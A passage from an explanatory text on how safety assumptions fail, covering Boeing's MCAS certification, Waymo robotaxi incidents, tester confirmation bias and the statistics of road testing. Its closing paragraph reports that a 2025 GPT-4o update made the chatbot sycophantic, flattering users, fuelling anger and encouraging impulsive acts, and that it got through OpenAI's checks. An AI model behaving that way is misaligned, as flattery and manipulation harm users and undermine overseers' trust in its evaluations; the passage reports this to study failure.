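No more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. At that rate, two crashes would take about 20,000 false activations on average. The NTSB examined three flights with a false activation, and two of them crashed. Three flights chosen because of accidents can't give a reliable failure rate, but they are very hard to reconcile with one in 10,000.

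Nobody had a good way to estimate $q$ either. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. Assuming a correct response avoided the question by treating $q$ as zero.

The class also affected the choice of sensors. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A "major" failure doesn't have to meet this standard. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react meant that it didn't rate the hazard as serious enough to require redundancy, such as a second sensor for MCAS. So an optimistic belief about pilots led to a weaker requirement for the machine, which made pilots more likely to face the failure.

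### What the simulator left out

Boeing used an engineering simulator to test how pilots reacted. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing repeated the evaluation after the 2016 redesign and kept the "major" classification.

Boeing told the NTSB that the tests concerned the response to an MCAS activation, whatever its cause. The engineers therefore didn't simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. In flight, such a sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. It also set off alerts that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, so a false stall warning was a poor clue that the aircraft was wrongly pushing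 its nose down.

The same omission appears in Boeing's internal discussions. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, another employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. At a meeting a week later, according to minutes quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, participants said that other systems such as the stick shaker would react to a failed sensor and that MCAS was "small in comparison". The participants saw no need for a redesign.

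They had treated the stick shaker as a reason not to worry about MCAS, and apparently didn't ask how the two together would affect a pilot who didn't know the cause. Boeing later said its experts and pilots had judged, from their collective experience, that crews could manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques. In December 2018 it told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. But when investigators of the Lion Air crash tried repeated activation in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot didn't counter.

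These exchanges make it hard to accept the judgement of Prokop's teams that reasonable effort couldn't have discovered the problem beforehand. Boeing's employees asked the right questions at least twice before certification. Hindsight makes their emails stand out from the thousands of others on a large project, but the questions were specific, and a simulator test with a failed sensor could have answered them directly.

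### A test pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing also had evidence that some pilots would be slow to respond. In November 2012, an engineer described simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, a turn that steadily tightens. One pilot, helped by teamwork in the cockpit, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover.

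Boeing also assumed a response time of four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traces the figure to guidance in which the FAA presumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within that time. An international panel of aviation authorities looked for studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none. It noted that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

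The engineer who reported the tests asked colleagues whether to rely on training and class the failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", or to assume that some pilots wouldn't recognise it quickly enough. Boeing chose "hazardous". Between 2015 and 2018, it repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents, which also described four seconds as typical.

The slow response came during a wind-up turn, and Boeing rated MCAS activation in ordinary flight separately, as "major", so the test did not directly contradict that rating. But it did show how much response times could vary between two professionals who worked for the manufacturer. With one slow pilot out of two, the true share of slow pilots could be almost anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Such a small sample makes it hard to justify calling the faster time "typical", and a safety margin has to cover slow pilots as well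 as typical ones.

The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the slow response, and Boeing could find no record of having shared any of the six documents. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf had prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of them. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known about the result when he approved MCAS. He also hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Commercial pressure and concealment may explain part of this, but a prediction about pilots can also go uncorrected because the people who approve it never see the evidence against it.

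### Three flights with the same fault

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. The NTSB compared that flight with the two that crashed.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° too high | About 20° too high | About 59° too high |
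| Alerts | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, and a general caution alert |
| Response to MCAS | Countered several activations, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 activations, but not the last few fully | Partly countered the first activation, countered the second, then used the cutout switches |
| What followed | Finished the flight with manual trim | Crashed after about 13 minutes | Electric trim apparently came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed after 6 minutes |

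None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely countered several activations before using the cutout switches. The captain then switched the electric trim back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. That crew also had help that Boeing could not count on every flight having. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the others what to do. He was not flying the aircraft, so he may have had more attention for the diagnosis.

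The captain reported the alerts after landing but didn't mention the cutout switches, so the next crew, on flight 610, lacked the most useful information. Both pilots were experienced. The captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. But Boeing had the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, so pilots had to recognise the effects of a function they had never heard of.

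Before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had described the symptoms of a faulty sensor in an emergency directive and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The crew did use the switches, but too late for the procedure to be enough. The aircraft was already trimmed so far nose-down that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

### How much the guidance and the crews explain

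After the first crash, an FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no violation of the regulations. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and the FAA had accepted them. This counts against attributing the error to overconfidence among a few MCAS engineers, because they had inherited the prediction from the regulator and from earlier aircraft.

However, as the NTSB points out, one condition for assuming a correct crew response under the guidance was that manufacturers had designed controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. The regulations also required them to consider the warnings that a crew would receive. A manufacturer that left most of those warnings out of its tests had little evidence that its design met the guidance's condition.

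The other reply is that the pilots could have recovered by managing the aircraft according to existing procedures. The NTSB argued this after Ethiopian investigators published their final report in December 2022. It agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The crew had left the engines at high thrust, for example, and high speed makes the manual trim wheel harder to turn.

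The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A crew that reduces thrust, trims fully and uses the cutout switches early can save the aircraft, as the previous Lion Air flight suggests. But safety assessors need to know how many crews will do all this while the stick shaker is active and the instruments disagree. The fact that a crew could recover doesn't show that recovery was likely enough to justify using one sensor.

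### What has changed since

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once each time the measured angle rose too high. Boeing also limited MCAS so that pilots could always counteract it with the control column alone, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Most of these changes made the aircraft less dependent on pilots diagnosing a problem quickly, so they were a more reliable fix than a better estimate of pilots' reaction times would have been.

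In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner. The act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without a modern system for alerting crews. Congress then exempted two later versions of the MAX from this rule, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

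The FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments in August 2024, and the regulation itself now provides that a catastrophic condition must not result from a single failure. But this ban doesn't apply to a failure that the manufacturer's engineers class as "major" rather than catastrophic because they assume that pilots will respond within seconds.

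## What happens when early assumptions no longer fit a larger fleet?

Some assumptions hold while a fleet is small and fail as it grows, unlike Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which were wrong before the 737 MAX carried its first passengers. The robotaxi company Waymo offers several possible examples, because it expanded quickly in 2025 and 2026 and had to explain its failures to regulators. In December 2025, NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the company's cars were driving 2 million miles a week. By February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

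### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, a car may first send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits until the assistant answers. The assistants don't steer the car or watch it continuously.

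Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, answers were slow, and some cars stood still on streets that were already jammed. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company was now refining the rule for its current scale.

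Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, and its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help, and in over 96 per cent of these the car then drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total doesn't measure how often the confirmation rule failed.

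The city bore some of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo had some warning about the hotline, because on 8 June dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

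The late-afternoon surge doesn't explain every problem, though. At about 2.20 p.m., when Waymo's cars were supposedly coping, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move one that was blocking traffic.

### How a queue forms

The confirmation rule works only if assistants can keep up with the requests. On an ordinary day, one car might request confirmation about a parked van and another about a traffic cone. These requests are independent, so they spread out over time. During a power cut, however, hundreds of cars send requests for the same reason within the same hour.

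In a hypothetical fleet, 40 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can handle 80 a minute. On ordinary days, requests arrive independently, averaging 50 a minute. Chance alone would push arrivals above 80 in only about one minute in 29,000, or roughly once every three weeks, and the assistants would soon catch up. A manager reviewing months of this data would see plenty of spare capacity.

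Now the power fails, and 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes, which makes 200 encounters a minute. For simplicity, this example leaves out all other requests. If a quarter of the cars request confirmation, the assistants receive 50 requests a minute and can keep up. If half do, they receive 100, which is 20 more than the 80 they can answer. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait 600 ÷ 80, or about 7.5 minutes.

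This calculation keeps 1,000 cars moving throughout, as if new ones kept arriving to replace those that stopped. In a fixed fleet the queue limits itself, because a waiting car doesn't reach any more dark signals. If a share $s$ of cars ask and $W$ cars have stopped, the queue stops growing when the remaining cars send exactly as many requests as the assistants can clear:

$$\frac{s\,(1000 - W)}{5} = 80$$

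| Share of cars that ask | Requests a minute at the start | Cars stopped once the queue is steady | How long each one stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 50 | About 24 | 30 seconds |
| Half | 100 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| All | 200 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |

When requests stay below the limit of 80 a minute, the assistants answer nearly every car immediately, so there is little warning of trouble. Something like this may explain why Waymo's cars kept working for hours before getting stuck. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and the darkness may also have led more cars to request help.

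The queue could be worse on real streets than the table suggests, because stopped cars cause jams, and jams create more situations that other cars may need help with. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. He speculates that Waymo may have handled requests as if each car were independent instead of part of a larger system. For example, if assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, the car at the front of a jam may have to wait while they help cars stuck behind it.

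Growth is dangerous only if the number of assistants doesn't keep pace with the number of cars. With 100 cars and the same 40 assistants, there would be no queue even if every car asked for help. With 100 cars and four assistants, the waits would be the same as in the table. A company may have a good reason to add assistants more slowly than cars. If a fleet sends four times as many independent requests, their random variation only doubles, so a large fleet needs fewer assistants per car on ordinary days. That saving disappears when one event affects all the cars at once, much as one software fault disabled both of Ariane 5's identical units.

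In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Outsiders can't calculate the queue for help from this ratio because they don't know how often cars request it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose that frequency.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the outage an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' software had failed (Fortune, 2025). In Zave and Jackson's terms, the waiting cars met their specification, which was to send a request and wait for an answer. The false domain assumption was that the answer would come quickly. Waymo's filing still says this "usually happens promptly", which was true on days when requests were independent.

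Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's director of product management told city supervisors cars in a region-wide outage no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. This addresses the cause of the spike in requests, which hiring more assistants would not. But the new rule relies on the domain assumptions that Waymo will learn of an outage quickly and still be able to reach its cars, and that the cars can cross safely without remote help. Smith asked what would happen if the outage also took down wireless communications. An earthquake could do that, and San Francisco has to plan for one. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

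### Driving on past school buses

Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, explains how this could happen. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

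Each part was sensible by itself, as were Uber's rules for pedestrians and for reclassified objects. The older feature was safe around school buses only if the prediction software didn't classify a waiting car as being in a stopped bus's way. Engineers could make that condition false by changing the prediction method, without touching the feature.

Waymo found the fault in October, corrected the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. That is fast for the car industry. But the fault didn't account for every incident. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a period starting before the August release. Austin's had recorded 23 by late January, and violations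 there continued after the fix.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Three passenger vehicles drove past the bus, and the Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove on, and a vehicle behind it followed.

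The car had correctly stopped for the bus, but it then accepted the assistant's wrong answer. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, but here its design relied on the assistant's judgement, as Boeing's had relied on the pilots'. A mistaken "Yes" would only keep the car waiting a little longer, while a mistaken "No" could send it towards a child. A specification could allow for this difference by keeping the car stopped until its own sensors detect that the stop arm has folded back, whatever the assistant answers. That might strand a car whose sensors are wrong, and stranded cars had just caused problems in San Francisco.

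The NTSB's account is preliminary, so it doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". Investigators expected the full inquiry to take 12 to 14 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating the cars. This is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped. Most of the school year came after that date and Waymo's weekly mileage was growing fast, so the rate per mile could have fallen while the number of incidents rose. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

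Waymo also stresses that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision. That is reassuring, but it is weak statistical evidence. By late January, Austin and Atlanta had recorded 32 violations. Even if each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a collision, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The true risk was probably far lower, since the cars could still detect and brake for a child, but the absence of collisions doesn't show how low it was.

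The company is confident that it does better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its safety chief as saying that people in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so a fair comparison needs both groups' violations per bus encountered.

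### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads "may slow but not stop" in this situation.

Waymo's car identified the deep water ahead, whereas Uber's car in Tempe never identified what was in front of it. Better detection would therefore not have helped Waymo's car. The fault was in its rule for responding to deep water, which treated slowing down as sufficient. A plausible reason for this rule is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, but the recall report doesn't give a cause.

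The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. The shortcoming may therefore have existed for years while few of the cars met a flooded high-speed road. As the fleet grew, it operated in more cities and more kinds of weather. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water on 4 April, 16 days before the incident that led to the recall.

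As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. Waymo then had to predict where deep water would be instead of how a car would handle it. This also proved difficult. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

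On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. They all run the same software, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead others. Waymo updated the software in June, but on 5 November three of its cars entered another closed section. Six days later, California banned the company from the state's freeways.

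The public record shows which assumptions failed in these cases, but not what the engineers were thinking. Somebody at Waymo may have considered a city-wide power cut and judged it too unlikely to plan for. The early confirmation rule may have acted as an anchor, or everyone may have been too busy with the expansion to revisit it. The filings would read the same in each case. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive called a September school-bus incident an "edge case", but a conference remark made after the incident is poor evidence of what the designers had believed.

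### Safer on average, with a faulty requirement

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In December 2025 it reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), by November 2026 the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

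These figures are compatible with everything above, because an average over all driving depends mostly on common situations. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a tenth of the human crash rate in ordinary driving but 50 times the human rate in some rare situation that makes up one mile in 10,000. If people crash equally often per mile in both, the system's overall rate relative to theirs is

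$$0.9999 \times 0.1 + 0.0001 \times 50 \approx 0.105$$

The system still has 89.5 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. Without the faulty rule it would have 90 per cent fewer, a difference too small to notice in crash statistics. But on a road and day where the rule fails, it makes the car 50 times as dangerous as a human driver.

A city also can't predict how many incidents to expect from an average rate alone. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, while accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year because the company had more cars there.

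Collision comparisons leave out some failures, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes or passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Keeping collision injuries low and letting ambulances through are separate requirements, and evidence that a fleet meets the first does little to show that it meets the second.

Comparing the car with a human driver can leave a requirement unexamined, even in a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. But the model starts from the situation the car was already in, presumably including its speed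 of 17 mph. NHTSA's investigation covers how the car was meant to behave near a school at drop-off time, including whether it should have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

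## Why does testing miss wrong assumptions?

Uber, Boeing and Waymo all tested their systems, but the tests didn't lead them to correct the assumptions that later failed. Part of the reason is how people choose test cases. The delivery robot passes its tests with cars at 59 and 61 metres. Only a faster car would expose its faulty rule, but the specification doesn't mention fast cars, so the tester has to think of trying one.

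### Testers check what the specification describes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In software testing, it usually appears as a positive test strategy, in which testers choose cases that should work if the program is correct. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tended to test only what the specification described. Greater expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this tendency.

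In a follow-up, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman asked testers to think aloud and found that their ideas about what to test came from the specification (*Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, 1994). *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005), a review of this work, reports a ratio of about four to one between tests meant to show that the program works and tests that challenge it. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they invented one and still favoured tests that the program should pass.

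*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combines the results of four experiments. In the first, at the University of Oulu, 43 master's students designed tests for an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. One group had 30 minutes and repeated reminders of the time, and the other had an hour. The researchers called a test "consistent" if it checked something in the specification and "inconsistent" if it checked something the specification left open. For example, if a specification states only that a phone-number field accepts digits, a test of whether it also accepts the plus sign in an international number is inconsistent.

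They scored each student with

$$z = \frac{c}{C} - \frac{ic}{IC}$$

where $c$ and $ic$ are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student designed, and $C$ and $IC$ are the numbers that were possible. The researchers put these at 18 and 50, after adding valid ideas from the students to their own list. A student with 6 consistent tests and 2 inconsistent ones would score 0.33 − 0.04, or 0.29. All 42 students with usable tests scored above zero, even though their lecturers had specifically encouraged them to think of inconsistent cases.

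The shorter time limit made no significant difference at Oulu, where the students with a full hour were, if anything, slightly more biased. In the four experiments combined, however, time pressure did increase the bias. The evidence for the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that deadlines increase it. Most of the Oulu students also had almost no testing experience. Testers do need to check that a program does what its specification requires, but the harm comes when they check nothing else and the specification is incomplete.

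Software testers differ widely in how much they test beyond normal use. In *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm asked 60 practitioners what share of their tests were negative tests, which usually cover invalid input and situations outside normal use. Twelve answered less than 5 per cent, 23 between 5 and 25 per cent, and 17 more than 25 per cent. The other eight didn't know. Having a language model write the tests may not help, since *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence that an older version of ChatGPT also had confirmation bias.

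### Rare failures need more miles than a test fleet can drive

Road testing doesn't depend on anyone's imagination, because other road users supply the surprises. But a test fleet may never meet the rare ones.

Suppose a vehicle fails at random, at a constant rate of $r$ failures per mile. Its chance of completing one mile without a failure is $1 - r$, and its chance of completing $n$ miles is $(1-r)^n$. When $r$ is small, this is very close to $e^{-rn}$. A clean test is convincing if a vehicle with a failure rate as high as $r$ would probably not have passed it. For a confidence level $C$, such a vehicle's chance of passing must be no more than $1 - C$:

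$$e^{-rn} \le 1 - C, \quad \text{so the shortest sufficient test is} \quad n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, so the test has to cover about $3/r$ miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes

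$$n = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more demanding claims and for less serious events.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
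|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this if it is true) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A single death during the test would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million.

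By the same formula, Uber could have learned little about its cars' death rate from 50,000 trips around the Tempe loop. Even if the cars had completed every trip without an operator intervening, those 560,000 miles would have ruled out only death rates above one per 187,000 miles, which is nearly 500 times the human average.

It isn't feasible to test whether an airliner has a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The test would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

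A fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released its product, and the public is taking part in the test.

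Waymo has come close to the smallest of the three figures for deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, including 50 million in the previous three months. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years. Waymo's record also includes at least one death. *Data*, a newspaper article about the company's safety record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the claim is about deaths the car causes or all deaths in crashes that involve it.

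The formula also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo changed its software and moved into new cities during those 271 million miles, so some of those miles were driven by older software on other roads. Lorenzo Strigini, the software-reliability researcher Jones was answering, accepts that this assumption is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under such favourable assumptions is certainly overoptimistic.

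### What minor incidents and simulation can add

Engineers can measure crash and injury rates much sooner than death rates, because crashes and injuries are far more common. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. With 64 crashes, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the crash rate to within about 25 per cent. According to Clubic, the institute found 68 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers, though 4 per cent more in Austin.

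These figures are good evidence about crashes, but using them to predict deaths means assuming that serious crashes make up the same share of all crashes for the machine as for people. Waymo's own figures are inconsistent with that assumption, because they show a larger reduction in serious injuries (95 per cent) than in injuries of any kind (82 per cent). Another system's share of serious crashes could instead be higher than people's. Uber's incident record before the death in Tempe, for example, did not measure the danger to pedestrians.

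The incidents also have to be recorded in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can veto what the driving software proposes. In their invented example, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake. Salako and Muhammad show that even an analyst who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A safe outcome after an intervention also doesn't show that the intervention was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation.

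Simulation lets engineers test a system over far more miles than they can drive on roads. By 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Engineers can also concentrate on dangerous scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. But a simulated result supports a claim about real roads only if the simulated cars, people and sensors behave like real ones, and if the engineers know roughly how common each scenario is. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found that neither testing scenarios nor driving road miles is always the better method.

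Engineers also have evidence from before the first test drive, such as design reviews and proofs about the code. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* combines this with road results, using Bayesian methods that start from a prior degree of confidence and update it. Suppose a braking rule is either sound or hides a fault that kills someone once per million miles on average, and the fleet drives a million miles without a death. A team that had put the chance of a fault at 10 per cent should now lower it to about 4 per cent, while a team that had started at 50 per cent should lower it to 27 per cent. The conclusion from the same road evidence depends heavily on how well the team judged its own design, so a team that was overconfident before the test will still be overconfident after it.

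### Checks that share the designers' assumptions

Another way to catch a mistake is to have separate people do the same work and compare the results. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about one input in 333,000. If a tenth of each version's failures happen on inputs that make all three fail, two or more will fail together on about one input in 10,000, over 30 times as often.

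Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions from the same requirements, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

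Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their original conclusion to the one problem they studied. The experiment shows that engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates together as if the versions failed independently, but not that extra versions are useless. The issue matters in practice again because language models have made extra versions easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with them. Versions from a single model may have even more in common than those written by the 27 people in the experiment.

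Independent programming can't correct a mistake in the specification. If 27 teams program the delivery robot correctly, all 27 versions will set off when a car is 70 metres away, however fast it is going, so a vote among them won't reveal the mistake.

A simulator has the same weakness if its builders take their figures from the same document. Suppose every simulated car approaches at 13.4 metres per second, as the robot's designers assumed. The robot will complete a million simulated crossings without being hit. By the formula above, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that the robot is hit at most three times per million crossings on streets where nobody speeds. More runs cannot reveal that people do speed, because the simulator contains no speeding drivers. Boeing's simulator tests similarly left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

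Engineers can reduce the problem by feeding the simulator data that the designers didn't supply, such as roadside speed measurements, and by varying each assumption until the system fails. Running the robot against faster and faster cars would show that the 60-metre rule fails at 15 metres per second. The simulator still couldn't show how many real cars go that fast, but the team would know that it had to find out.

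### How a flattering chatbot passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. Although it concerns a chatbot rather than a vehicle, the account describes in unusual detail what each test measured.

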